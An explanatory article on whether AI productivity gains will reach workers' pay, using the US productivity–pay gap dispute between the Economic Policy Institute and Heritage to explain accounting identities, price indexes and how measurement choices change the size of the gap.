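# Will AI productivity gains reach workers' pay? What the US productivity–pay dispute shows about how to measure it

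## What the question means: productivity, pay and the three gaps between them

Labor productivity is an economy's inflation-adjusted output per hour of work. When it rises, each hour of work leaves more to divide among workers, owners and everyone else, so pay can rise too. For about 25 years after 1948, the hourly pay of ordinary American workers kept pace with productivity. Since the 1970s, productivity has grown faster than their pay on most measures. The productivity–pay gap is the difference between the two growth rates since a chosen starting year.

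Economists disagree about how much of that gap is real. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with ties to labor unions, has drawn attention to it since 1994 and blames rising inequality. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, holds that the gap almost vanishes when pay and productivity are measured consistently. For 1973 to 2014, a 2015 EPI paper put productivity growth at 72 percent and the typical worker's pay growth at 9 percent, while *Workers' Compensation* (Sherk 2016), written for Heritage, put productivity growth at 81 percent and pay growth at 78 percent.

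AI has made the question current again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would need for it. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of around 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. By then, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still did worse than people on work that called for judgment. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the times are those of a person new to the project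 (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so a model that can finish a week-long software task cannot necessarily do every week-long job.

Official statistics show productivity growing faster than pay. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier and real hourly compensation was 0.7 percent higher, according to the revised edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That 1.7-point gap is uncertain, since the Bureau's preliminary estimate five weeks earlier was 1.1 points.

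### Output per hour, compensation, prices and the labor share

The Bureau computes output per hour by dividing an index of real (inflation-adjusted) output by an index of hours worked, including the hours of the self-employed and unpaid family members. The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households. That sector produced about 76 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. Some analysts also subtract depreciation, the output needed to replace worn-out capital, and call the result net productivity. EPI does this because it says that output can't go to pay or profits.

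Compensation is wages and salaries plus other employer costs, such as health insurance premiums, pension contributions and payroll taxes. It measures pay better than wages alone because an employer who spends more on insurance is spending more on the worker. The Bureau has no direct figure for the labor income of self-employed people, so it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector.

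Average pay can also rise when most workers get no raise. The Economic Policy Institute imagines a firm whose whole income of $250,000 goes to five workers earning $50,000 each. The next year income doubles to $500,000, but four of the workers still earn $50,000 and the fifth now earns $300,000. Average pay has doubled along with income. Many studies therefore look at a "typical" worker. Some use the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half. Others use the average for production and nonsupervisory workers, a group that includes roughly 80 percent of private-sector employees but leaves out executives and other managers.

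A price index tracks how the cost of a set of goods and services changes over time. Dividing a dollar amount by the index gives a real amount. But workers do not buy the same things they make. The Consumer Price Index (CPI) and the Personal Consumption Expenditures index (PCE) cover what households buy, including imported oil, while the implicit price deflator (IPD) covers what the economy produces, including machine tools and business computers. A sharp fall in computer prices therefore affects the IPD much more than the CPI or PCE.

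The labor share is the fraction of output that workers receive as compensation. If a sector produces $100 of output and pays $60 in compensation, its labor share is 60 percent. The rest goes mainly to the owners of capital.

### The identity

These quantities fit together exactly. Write Y for the value of output in current dollars, W for total compensation in current dollars, H for hours worked, PY for the price index of output and PC for the price index of consumer goods. Then:

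productivity = Y / (PY × H)

average real pay = W / (PC × H)

Divide the second by the first. The hours cancel, and what remains is:

average real pay / productivity = (W / Y) × (PY / PC)

The first term on the right is the labor share. The second is the ratio of output prices to consumer prices, which economists often call labor's terms of trade: the price of what workers make relative to the price of what they buy. To get from the average worker to the typical one, multiply both sides by typical pay over average pay:

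typical real pay / productivity = (W / Y) × (PY / PC) × (typical pay / average pay)

If typical pay falls behind productivity, at least one of the three terms on the right must have fallen. Workers as a group may be getting a smaller share of output, the things they buy may have risen in price faster than the things they make, or pay may have become more unequal. These are the only possibilities if the data are consistent. Output, compensation and hours must cover the same part of the economy, and the productivity figure and the labor share must either both subtract depreciation from output or both include it. *Labour Productivity and the Distribution of Real Earnings in Canada, 1976-2014* (Uguccioni, Sharpe and Murray, 2016) starts from the version for average pay. EPI inverts the version for typical pay, putting productivity on top, so the number rises as the gap widens.

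In an invented example, an economy starts with a labor share of 60 percent, a price ratio of 1 and typical pay at 80 percent of average pay.

| | Start | End | End ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Output prices ÷ consumer prices | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Typical pay ÷ average pay | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Product of the three | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Typical pay ends about 19 percent behind productivity, but it may still have risen. If productivity rose by 50 percent over the same years, typical pay rose by about 22 percent, since 1.50 × 0.81 is roughly 1.22. Pay inequality accounts for about half of the shortfall, and the labor share and prices account for about a quarter each.

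Someone else could take the same economy and report a much smaller gap without making any mistake. With average pay in place of typical pay, the last term drops out and the shortfall is about 10 percent (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90). With average pay and a single price index for both pay and output, only the labor share remains, and the shortfall is 5 percent. Uguccioni and colleagues describe a pair of names for the two ends of this range, which they take from the economists Pessoa and Van Reenen. "Gross decoupling" compares productivity with the median worker's real hourly earnings, and "net decoupling" compares it with average compensation under a common price index. (This "net" has nothing to do with depreciation.)

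EPI and Heritage stand near opposite ends of that range. EPI's main chart compares the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, adjusted with consumer prices, with productivity adjusted with output prices, so all three terms can contribute to the gap. For Heritage, Sherk compares the average compensation of all employees with productivity and adjusts both with the same output price index, so only the labor share can contribute. In the invented economy, EPI's method would show a gap of 19 percent and Sherk's a gap of 5 percent.

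The two also address different questions. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* examines whether typical workers share in the benefits of growth. Sherk examines whether businesses pay their employees, taken together, in line with what they produce, and grants that anyone interested in living standards should use consumer prices. EPI's reply, *American pay and productivity for typical workers*, attributes the disagreement to Sherk's leaving out inequality. That fairly describes the largest difference between them, but it doesn't cover the price index or Sherk's treatment of the self-employed. Neither result refutes the other. Average compensation could track productivity perfectly while most workers got none of the gains, as in the five-worker firm, and a large gap for typical workers does not by itself show that employers as a group are keeping a larger share of revenue.

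### What the identity can and cannot explain

Real data rarely split as neatly as the invented example. Uguccioni and colleagues found that Canadian productivity grew 1.12 percent a year between 1976 and 2014, while the median worker's real hourly earnings grew 0.09 percent. They attributed 51 percent of the difference to rising inequality, 30 percent to the falling labor share and 19 percent to prices. Because their median figure covers earnings and not full compensation, they also needed a fourth term for employer contributions to social insurance, which was about zero. *Decomposing the Productivity-Wage Nexus in Selected OECD Countries, 1986-2013* (2016), a similar study of 11 rich countries, found no common cause, although inequality grew in most of them.

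The method also works for a single year. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary figures for the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.1 percent and average real compensation rose 1.0 percent. Compensation per unit of output rose 2.4 percent while output prices rose 4.1 percent, so the labor share fell by about 1.7 percent. Consumer prices rose about 3.5 percent, less than output prices, which added about 0.6 percent to real compensation. The three changes give 2.1 − 1.7 + 0.6 = 1.0. The fall in the labor share alone would have left a gap of about 1.7 points between productivity and pay. Prices narrowed it to 1.1 points, although they have usually widened the gap in the US since the 1970s. Inequality isn't part of this calculation because the Bureau's compensation series is an average.

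The decomposition does not identify a cause. Uguccioni and colleagues state that it is an accounting exercise and cannot settle whether the gap widened because inequality rose or measured inequality rose because the gap widened. A fall in the labor share might come from automation, weaker unions or firms with more power to raise prices, and the arithmetic would be the same in each case. Explaining the gap requires a model of how pay responds to those forces, or evidence that isolates one of them.

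### Three meanings of pass-through

"Pass-through" is the usual word for how much of a productivity gain shows up in pay, but people use it in at least three different senses.

In its oldest use, "gap" means that the trends in productivity and pay have separated. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, call this "divergence". The EPI–Heritage dispute is almost entirely about divergence, and the identity is the right tool for it.

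In a second use, the question is how much pay growth speeds up when productivity growth speeds up by one percentage point and everything else stays equal. Greenspon and colleagues call a failure of pay to respond "delinkage", and *Productivity and Pay*, by Stansbury and Summers, examines the question for typical American workers. As Stansbury and Summers wrote on VoxEU, an economics site, two series can diverge without any break in the causal link between them, because other factors may have come into play. Suppose that weaker unions and foreign competition take 0.8 points off pay growth every year. When productivity grows by 1 percent, pay grows by 0.2 percent; when productivity grows by 2 percent, pay grows by 1.2 percent. The gap widens at the same rate in both cases, but the whole extra point of productivity growth goes into pay. Pay and productivity can also rise together for years by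 coincidence, without a causal link.

The difference matters for policy. If typical pay hardly responds to productivity, faster growth will do little for most workers until something else changes, which is close to EPI's view. If productivity lifts pay while other forces push it down, typical workers are better off with faster growth even as the gap widens. Summers and Stansbury (2017) made the second point in *Productivity Still Matters for Worker Paychecks*.

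The third meaning, the one relevant to the debate about AI, is what share of the gain caused by AI goes to workers. Measuring that share requires knowing what output and pay would have been without AI, which a chart of national totals does not show. The Bureau describes its productivity figures as the joint effect of many influences, including technology, capital investment, the use of existing capacity, managerial skill and the effort of the workforce. AI could therefore account for much or very little of a rise in output per hour in 2026.

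The units differ as well, so two studies could report different pass-through for the same event. Suppose a worker produces $100 an hour and earns $60. AI raises output to $110, and the employer raises pay by the same 10 percent, to $66. Pass-through is 100 percent in the second sense, because pay and productivity both rose 10 percent. In the third sense it is 60 percent, because the worker received $6 of the extra $10.

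Every quantity in the identity is measured per hour worked, so a person who loses a job drops out of both sides. If one worker earns $20 an hour and another $40, and software replaces the first, average hourly pay rises from $30 to $40 even though nobody got a raise.

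## The national accounts read two ways: EPI and Heritage

EPI shows the gap by charting output per hour across the US economy against the hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, with both lines starting at 100 in early 1948. Sherk's 2016 paper for Heritage uses the same official statistics, but its two lines stay close together until 2014. Each calculation has only a few steps, and EPI and Heritage agree on much more of the arithmetic than their conclusions suggest.

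### How EPI builds its chart

The fullest description of the method is in the August 2021 edition of the Economic Policy Institute's *Productivity–Pay Tracker*. For the productivity line, EPI starts with a Bureau of Labor Statistics series for real output per hour in the total economy. Unlike the Bureau's headline series, it covers farms, government and nonprofits. EPI multiplies it by the ratio of net to gross domestic product, which takes out depreciation. The series still reflects output prices at that point, so EPI puts it back into current dollars with the price index for net domestic product (PY) and divides by a consumer price index (PC):

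productivity line = real output per hour × (net product / gross product) × (PY / PC)

EPI calls the result "effective" productivity, because it measures how much an hour of work could add to household consumption.

All of these choices lower measured productivity growth and so narrow the gap. In its 2015 paper, the Economic Policy Institute estimated that total-economy output per hour grew 1.52 percent a year from 1973 to 2014, a quarter of a percentage point below the nonfarm business figure. Subtracting depreciation lowered the rate to 1.33 percent. The institute later switched to consumer prices, which cut total net productivity growth for 1979 to 2019 from 72.0 percent to 59.7 percent, according to its *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*.

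For the pay line, EPI takes what production and nonsupervisory workers in private companies earn per hour on average. This comes from the payroll survey, in which the Bureau asks employers about jobs, hours and pay. EPI would use the median wage, but that series begins only in 1973. It divides the wage by a consumer price index and then adds benefits, which the survey leaves out. To do that, it works out the ratio of total compensation to wages for all workers in the economy and multiplies the typical worker's wage by it:

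pay line = (hourly wage / PC) × (real compensation / real wages, all workers)

The multiplication assumes that benefits grew as fast relative to wages for typical workers as for everyone else. If employers improved benefits mainly for better-paid staff, the line overstates the growth of typical pay.

In the Economic Policy Institute's table of July 2026, the productivity index rose about 93 percent, from 216.8 in the fourth quarter of 1979 to 418.8 in the first quarter of 2026. The pay index rose about 34 percent, from 190.7 to 254.9. EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap* has a newer table that runs to the third quarter of 2026 and shows increases of 96 and 33 percent. By then, typical pay had fallen about 32 percent relative to productivity since 1979. Most of the lost pay growth came early. The pay index did not rise above its late-1979 level again until the last quarter of 1997, when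 productivity was already 22 percent higher. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.0 percent and typical pay rose 0.4 percent.

Job losses can also lift the pay line. In the second quarter of 2020 it rose 5 percent, largely because the pandemic layoffs fell hardest on low-paid workers. The index stood at 253.7 in that quarter and at 253.8 in the third quarter of 2026.

Until August 2021, EPI adjusted productivity with output prices and pay with consumer prices, and Sherk criticized that version of the chart. EPI now adjusts both with consumer prices, so the objection about mismatched indexes doesn't apply to the current chart. The Economic Policy Institute's *Productivity and pay indexes* (2025) lists the index as the extended chained CPI, which allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. The index changes, together with routine data revisions, narrowed the measured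 gap. For 1973 to 2014, EPI's 2015 paper reported growth of 72 percent in productivity and 9 percent in typical pay. The 2026 table reports 63 and 17 percent, which leaves typical pay 28 percent behind productivity instead of 37 percent.

### How EPI divides the gap

In the 2015 paper, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel split the gap into its sources using annual growth rates for 1973 to 2014. They used the median worker instead of production and nonsupervisory workers. Net productivity grew 1.33 percent a year. Average compensation grew 1.20 percent a year when adjusted with output prices and 0.87 percent with consumer prices. Median compensation grew 0.20 percent a year.

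Each drop corresponds to a term in the identity. The drop from 1.33 to 1.20 reflects the fall in the labor share, the one from 1.20 to 0.87 consumer prices rising faster than output prices, and the one from 0.87 to 0.20 rising inequality of pay. The Economic Policy Institute repeated the calculation in 2021 for 1979 to 2019.

| Share of the gap between net productivity and median pay | 1973–2014 (2015 paper) | 1979–2019 (2021 update) | 2000–2019 (2021 update) |
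|---|---|---|---|
| Pay inequality | 58.9% | 62.2% | 44.5% |
| Fall in the labor share | 11.5% | 18.8% | 47.5% |
| Consumer prices rising faster than output prices | 29.6% | 19.0% | 8.0% |
| Size of the gap, points a year | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Pay inequality is the largest source of the productivity–pay gap over the full period. Since 2000, the labor share has contributed about as much as pay inequality, and prices have contributed little.

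EPI now states that the entire gap in its chart reflects rising inequality. That follows almost automatically from the 2021 change. Once both lines use consumer prices, the price term drops out, leaving the labor share and the spread of pay, and EPI counts both as inequality. EPI said it made the change because critics could use any part of the gap that had other sources to "muddy the waters". But the inequality term also includes any error in the wage survey that makes typical pay look too low. A small price effect also remained in the 2021 method, because EPI deflated employer health insurance with an index that rises faster than the one it applied to productivity.

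*The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States* (Mishel and Bivens, 2021) attributes the divergence to employers' growing power over workers, a claim that needs evidence beyond the national accounts.

### Sherk's recalculation for 1973 to 2014

Sherk first applies EPI's 2015 method to the nonfarm business sector. EPI's chart covers the whole economy, but Sherk leaves out government and nonprofits because they do not sell their output, so statisticians value it at its production cost. Sherk acknowledges that the whole-economy version shows a smaller gap. Sherk then changes one thing at a time, starting from the nonfarm version.

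| Step | Productivity growth | Pay growth | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPI's method, applied to nonfarm business | 91% | 10% | 81 |
| Count all employees, and include bonuses, commissions and stock options | 91% | 47% | 44 |
| Adjust pay with the PCE instead of the CPI | 91% | 62% | 29 |
| Adjust pay with output prices instead of the PCE | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Remove the self-employed from productivity | 81% | 78% | 3 |

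By Sherk's count, whose pay and which kinds of pay to include explain 45 percent of the original gap. Price indexes explain 39 percent and the self-employed 13 percent, which leaves 4 percent unexplained. (The shares add to 101 because of rounding.)

These percentages depend on the order of the steps. Output prices rose less than the CPI over the period, so switching to them raises the final level of real pay by about 21 percent. Sherk applies that increase to average pay, which had already grown 47 percent, and it adds 31 points. If he had applied it first to the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, which had grown 10 percent, it would have added only about 23 points, bringing growth to 33 percent. Counting all employees would then have added the other 45 points. In that order, the change in prices explains 29 percent of the gap and the change in which workers are counted explains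 56 percent.

Using growth rates, as EPI does, avoids the problem because the order no longer matters. When Sherk's own figures are recalculated this way, about 53 percent of the gap comes from the difference between average and typical pay, 35 percent from prices, 10 percent from the self-employed and 3 percent from the remainder. For the same years, EPI attributes 59 percent to pay inequality, 30 percent to prices and 11 percent to the labor share. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different sectors and define the typical worker differently, but in both, more than half of the gap comes from the difference between average and typical pay, and about a third comes from prices.

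The reordering also shows how much of Sherk's result depends on the switch to average pay. If Sherk is right about output prices and the self-employed, but we still measure the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, their pay rises about 33 percent while productivity rises 81 percent. The gap shrinks from 81 points to 48, and only the switch to average pay can close the rest.

### Benefits, bonuses and stock pay

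EPI and Heritage both count benefits as part of pay, although a common account of the dispute says that EPI compares productivity with wages alone. Sherk wrote in 2016 that virtually all researchers agree benefits should be included.

Heritage's earlier papers gave more prominence to benefits and disputed charts that used wages or family income. Sherk (2008), in *Workers' Compensation Growing with Their Productivity*, started from a comparison showing that productivity had risen 110 percent since 1968 while median family income had risen only 26 percent. Sherk made two corrections, counting benefits and using a single price index, and found that compensation had risen 103 percent. Sherk also replaced the median with an average but did not list that change as a correction.

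Productivity doubled from 1973 to 2012, while the real hourly wage in the payroll survey fell 7 percent, according to Sherk's *Productivity and Compensation* (2013). Replacing that wage with the total compensation of all workers turned the fall into a 30 percent rise. Adjusting for inflation with the PCE price index increased the rise to 56 percent, and adjusting with output prices increased it to 77 percent.

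Benefits explain only about 8 of the 37 points between the 7 percent fall and the 30 percent rise. By Sherk's figures, benefits grew from 13 to 20 percent of compensation, so total compensation per dollar of wages rose from about $1.15 to $1.25, or about 9 percent. Applying that increase to the payroll-survey wage turns the 7 percent fall into a 1 percent rise. The other 29 points must come mainly from adding managers and other salaried staff, along with their bonuses and stock options. Sherk noted in 2013 that it was unclear how much each factor contributed. The 2016 paper drew on a study by the economists Champagne, Kurmann and Stewart, who attributed 30 percent of the difference between the payroll survey and full compensation to benefits.

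*The Compensation/Productivity Link Is Indeed Broken*, the Economic Policy Institute's answer to the 2013 paper, accepted the arithmetic of that paper's points about compensation, price indexes and depreciation, but said that EPI's own work generally allowed for them already. Depreciation had been Sherk's main explanation for the remaining gap between 77 and 100 percent. Companies now spend more on computers and software, which last only a few years, and money spent replacing them cannot go to pay. The same is true of AI servers. By 2016 Sherk, like EPI, was using net productivity.

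The remaining dispute about benefits is over how fast they grew. Bivens and Mishel calculated that benefits rose from 18.3 percent of compensation in 1979 to 19.7 percent in 2014, while Sherk calculated a rise from 14.4 to 18.4 percent. The difference comes from health insurance. EPI adjusted it for inflation with a medical price index, adjusted everything else with a general one, and added the results. Sherk objected that real amounts from different chained indexes don't add up to a meaningful total, and cited a warning from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. Sherk instead calculated the benefits share in current dollars.

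Sherk is right about the adding-up, but there is still a reason to treat health insurance separately. When medical prices rise faster than other prices, an employer can pay a higher premium for the same care, leaving the worker no better off. Sherk estimates that this makes a difference of about 3 percentage points to pay growth between 1979 and 2014. The Economic Policy Institute replied that the difference comes to about 0.1 percent a year and would not change its conclusions.

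Bonuses and stock options matter far more. In the step that took pay growth from 10 to 47 percent, Sherk attributes about two-fifths of the increase (roughly 15 points) to irregular payments, mainly bonuses and stock options, and just under three-fifths (roughly 21 points) to covering the whole workforce. The payroll survey includes a bonus only if the employer pays it every pay period. EPI's adjustment for benefits cannot make up for this omission, because the national accounts classify bonuses, commissions and stock options as wages, which puts them on the wages side of the ratio EPI uses.

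Bivens replied that performance pay has grown mostly in the upper part of the pay distribution, so leaving it out has little effect on measured pay for typical workers. The evidence mostly supports this. The study behind Sherk's two-fifths figure found that the irregular payments went primarily to highly paid employees. Some did reach other workers, though. In 2008 Sherk cited research showing that the share of jobs with some form of performance pay rose from 30 percent in 1976 to 45 percent in 1998. EPI's line therefore probably understates typical pay growth a little, but neither side gives a figure for how much.

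Stock options are also hard to classify as labor or capital income. The Economic Policy Institute noted in 2015 that option gains depend on share prices and that many analysts think they could count as capital income. Executives' realized options equaled about 1 percent of corporate-sector income in 2006. Reclassifying them would lower measured average compensation and attribute part of the productivity–pay gap to labor's share of income instead of pay inequality, but the typical worker's pay would trail productivity by just as much.

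If the companies that profit from AI pay their staff largely in stock, average compensation will rise with the gains, but EPI's pay line will not include those payments.

### The payroll survey and the self-employed

The survey behind EPI's pay line has known defects. Most firms do not classify their staff as supervisory or nonsupervisory, so when the Bureau asks for the wages of production and nonsupervisory employees, many seem to report only hourly workers, which leaves out salaried employees who belong in the group. Champagne, Kurmann and Stewart concluded that the workers whose pay employers report are not representative of the nonfarm business sector. Sherk also cites research by Bureau economists, which found that wages for these "typical" employees grew much more slowly in the payroll survey than in the household survey, which asks people about their own pay.

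EPI's best defense is that a second measure gives a similar result. In its 2015 paper, the median worker's compensation, which comes from the household survey, grew 8.7 percent between 1973 and 2014, compared with 9.2 percent for production and nonsupervisory workers, whose figure comes from the payroll survey. The median result can be true even if the research Sherk cites is right, because that research concerns the average pay of a broad group. Well-paid salaried workers pull up that average but don't affect the median in the same way. A flaw in the payroll survey therefore weakens only one of EPI's two measures of typical pay.

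Sherk's criticism of the early part of the chart is harder to answer. The wage series for production and nonsupervisory workers begins in 1964. For 1948 to 1964, EPI uses wage growth in goods-producing industries, mainly manufacturing and construction, and assumes that wages for other production and nonsupervisory workers grew at the same rate. In 1964 those industries employed only 38 percent of production and nonsupervisory workers. Their workers put in longer hours and were 78 percent male, compared with 63 percent in private services. After 1964, when the Bureau has data for both, wages grew faster in goods production than in the private sector as a whole. If that was also true before 1964, typical pay kept up with productivity less closely in the postwar years than the chart suggests, though the gap since 1979 would be unaffected.

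The two lines also cover different people. The productivity line includes the output of government employees and the self-employed, but the pay line excludes their earnings. By Sherk's count, private-sector production and nonsupervisory jobs make up about 63 percent of all US jobs. EPI's figure of roughly 80 percent is a share of private-sector employees only.

Sherk treats the inclusion of the self-employed as a separate error. In Sherk's example, a self-employed plumber keeps everything the business produces, so the plumber's output can't be used to judge whether firms pay their employees fairly. The income of sole proprietors grew from 8.8 percent of net output in nonfarm business in 1973 to 11.4 percent in 2014. When Sherk subtracts that income from output and the hours of the self-employed from total hours, productivity growth falls from 91 to 81 percent.

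Bivens objected that Sherk had made no visible adjustment to hours, but Sherk's appendix describes dividing by the hours of employees alone. Bivens also argued that leaving out the self-employed widens the gap only if their hourly income grew faster than the pay of the workers in EPI's measure, and that Sherk had offered no evidence of this. The data do suggest that it grew faster, since the self-employed received a growing share of output while their recorded hours fell from the mid-1990s. But the recorded hours may be too low. Sherk notes that tax records show many more people paying self-employment tax, while the Bureau's surveys show no increase in the number who call themselves self-employed, perhaps because people with side jobs don't mention them. If so, some of the growth in output per self-employed hour comes from undercounting hours.

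Proprietors' income also mixes pay for work with returns on capital such as a shop or a truck, so removing it takes out some capital income too. None of this changes the result much, because the whole issue accounts for 10 points of the 81-point gap in Sherk's figures.

### What both sides accept

Sherk also ran the calculation for the total economy, in a form meant for comparison with EPI's 2015 figures. The results nearly match.

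| Growth from 1973 to 2014, total economy | EPI (2015) | Sherk (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, consumer prices | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Average pay, consumer prices | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Average pay, output prices | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| Net productivity | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Net productivity without the self-employed | not calculated | 66.4% |

EPI and Heritage are usually seen as disagreeing about the gap, but their figures in this table follow the same pattern. In both, typical pay grows far more slowly than average pay, and average pay grows nearly as fast as net productivity when the two are adjusted with the same price index. EPI and Sherk both accept that analysts should count benefits, subtract depreciation, and use consumer prices to measure living standards. Sherk also says critics are correct that median compensation has grown more slowly than average productivity.

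In a footnote, Sherk also gives an improved estimate of EPI's pay measure. It keeps production and nonsupervisory workers but uses the PCE instead of the CPI and calculates benefits in current dollars. These workers' compensation then rises 24.4 percent between 1973 and 2014, well over twice EPI's figure and about a third of the growth in net productivity.

EPI's main reply is that Heritage makes the gap between productivity and pay disappear by using average pay, which hides inequality. EPI illustrates this with an example of a five-worker firm, and Sherk's own evidence supports it.

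That evidence comes from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates, which Sherk used to compare households at different income levels. The estimates cover labor compensation per household since 1979 for households without children or elderly members, while the productivity figure covers the whole economy.

| Income group | Growth in labor compensation since 1979 |
|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 58% |
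| Second fifth | 20% |
| Middle fifth | 18% |
| Fourth fifth | 32% |
| Top fifth | 69% |
| *Productivity* | *58%* |

In three of the five groups, compensation grew at most slightly more than half as fast as productivity. The top fifth receives far more than a fifth of all earnings, so its growth dominates the average. Sherk cautions that the comparison is inexact because it sets annual household income against hourly productivity. A household can earn more by working longer hours, and the figures include households where nobody works. The 58 percent for the bottom fifth could therefore reflect more people working as well as higher hourly pay. The CBO's estimates also include the part of the corporate tax that it thinks falls on workers.

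Bivens and Mishel found a similar pattern in individual workers' Social Security wage records from 1979 to 2013. Annual wages rose 15.2 percent for the bottom 90 percent of earners, 37.2 percent for those between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and 137.7 percent for the top 1 percent, while net productivity rose 61.9 percent. Sherk objected that these figures leave out benefits, use a different price index from the productivity series, and include elderly people who work fewer hours. These are reasonable objections to the size of the differences, but they don't change the ranking, and Sherk's own table shows the middle lagging by a similar amount.

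### Did typical workers become more productive?

The remaining disagreement is about what slow pay growth for typical workers means. Sherk argues that competition forces firms to pay workers what they produce, and that productivity grew unevenly among workers. Computers took over much of the work of secretaries and assemblers, which reduced demand for routine skills and raised demand for others. On this view, pay still follows productivity, so the paper recommends helping workers become more productive through better schools, cheaper college and fewer occupational licenses.

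EPI answers that the typical worker's productivity cannot have stalled. In the 2015 paper, Bivens and Mishel pointed out that about 40 percent of productivity growth after 1979 came from workers having more and better equipment, which reached cashiers and construction workers as well as doctors. Typical workers also became older and better educated. The share of low-wage workers with at least some college rose from 24.6 to 45.0 percent between 1979 and 2014. Wages lagged productivity even for people earning more than 90 percent of the workforce, who presumably had useful skills. In EPI's *Connecting the dots on the divergence between pay and productivity*, Mishel suggested that critics tell workers that their stagnant pay reflects their own failure to become more productive.

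Both sides need to know the median worker's productivity, but nobody observes it across the economy. Sherk infers it from pay, assuming that competition keeps the two equal. Slow pay growth then counts as evidence of slow productivity growth, so the test can't show that the theory is wrong. EPI infers productivity from schooling, age and equipment, which is better evidence but still indirect, because a worker can gain a degree and a faster computer while demand for their work falls.

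Sherk and Bivens also disagree about data by industry. Sherk compared 154 industries between 1987 and 2013 and found that an industry with 1 percent more productivity growth tended to have about 0.43 percent more pay growth. Productivity rose 150 percent and pay 126 percent in oil and gas extraction, while in grocery stores productivity rose 16 percent and pay 19 percent. Bivens replied that Sherk had applied the same price index to every industry, so the comparison was in effect between pay and revenue per hour. Revenue per hour can rise because workers produce more or because prices go up, and oil prices rose a great deal over those years.

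## Which prices to use: what workers buy or what they make

All figures for real pay and real output depend on a price index. In both EPI's and Sherk's accounting, the choice of index explains about a third of the gap between productivity and pay that opened after 1973. Heritage and EPI disagree about whether that third reflects anything that happened to workers.

### How the three indexes differ

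| | CPI | PCE index | Output deflator (IPD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What urban households pay for themselves | What households buy, plus health care that employers and governments pay for, plus spending by nonprofits that serve households | What the economy or a sector produces, including equipment, software and exports |
| Imports | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Basket | Fixed between occasional updates | Changes every year | Changes every year |
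| Source of the weights | A survey of households | Business sales records | Business sales records |

The basket matters because people switch to cheaper goods when prices change. The CPI is close to what economists call a Laspeyres index, which prices the old basket at new prices. A Paasche index prices the new basket at old and new prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the PCE and the output deflator with a Fisher index, which averages the two, and it links each year's result to the next:

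Laspeyres = sum of (new price × old quantity) / sum of (old price × old quantity)

Paasche = sum of (new price × new quantity) / sum of (old price × new quantity)

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Suppose a household buys 10 pounds of beef and 10 pounds of chicken, both at $10 a pound. Beef goes up to $15, and the household switches to 5 pounds of beef and 15 of chicken. For these same purchases, inflation is 25 percent by the Laspeyres index, 12.5 percent by the Paasche index and about 18.6 percent by the Fisher index.

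The weights in a price index determine how much each price change counts. The CPI takes its weights from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which households report their spending. People remember rent and utility bills but forget small, irregular purchases, so the survey overstates the share of the budget that goes to housing and energy. Sherk points out that housing and energy prices have risen faster than others, which pushes the CPI up. The PCE and the output deflator draw on businesses' sales records, so forgetting affects them much less.

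### A plumber who seems underpaid

The case for using one index throughout rests on Sherk's example of a self-employed plumber who earns $50,000 a year. That is worth $10,500 in 1973 dollars when adjusted with the CPI, but $12,700 when treated as output and adjusted with the output deflator. The plumber keeps everything the business takes in, so the apparent gap of a fifth between what he produces and what he earns comes entirely from using two indexes.

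Sherk argues that output prices are the right ones for judging employers, because firms pay their staff out of what they sell. When oil prices rise, nurses can afford less, but nobody expects hospitals to change nurses' pay because of it. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein also objected to adjusting pay and productivity with different indexes. Sherk cites Robert Lawrence, who served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, as reaching the same conclusion.

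The Economic Policy Institute focuses on living standards. In its 2015 paper, Bivens and Mishel wrote that real wages would have kept up better with productivity if workers consumed machine tools as well as groceries. They argued that the difference between consumer and output prices is a fact about the economy. For example, if firms that sell consumer goods gained monopoly power and raised their markups, consumer prices would rise faster than output prices. Anyone who wants productivity to raise living standards would need to know that.

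Suppose a plumber makes as many repairs as in 1973 and charges the same for each, while food and rent cost a fifth more. The plumber still keeps all the money from the repairs, but it buys about a sixth less. A gap between the prices of what workers make and what they buy is therefore not evidence that employers are holding back pay, but it can still leave workers worse off.

Both sides also cite the economist Dean Baker. Sherk cites his finding that pay tracks productivity when both cover the same workers and use the same measure of inflation. EPI cites his argument that analysts who want a single index should adjust productivity with consumer prices, to get the "usable" productivity growth that can raise living standards. These positions are compatible because Baker objects to using different indexes for pay and productivity.

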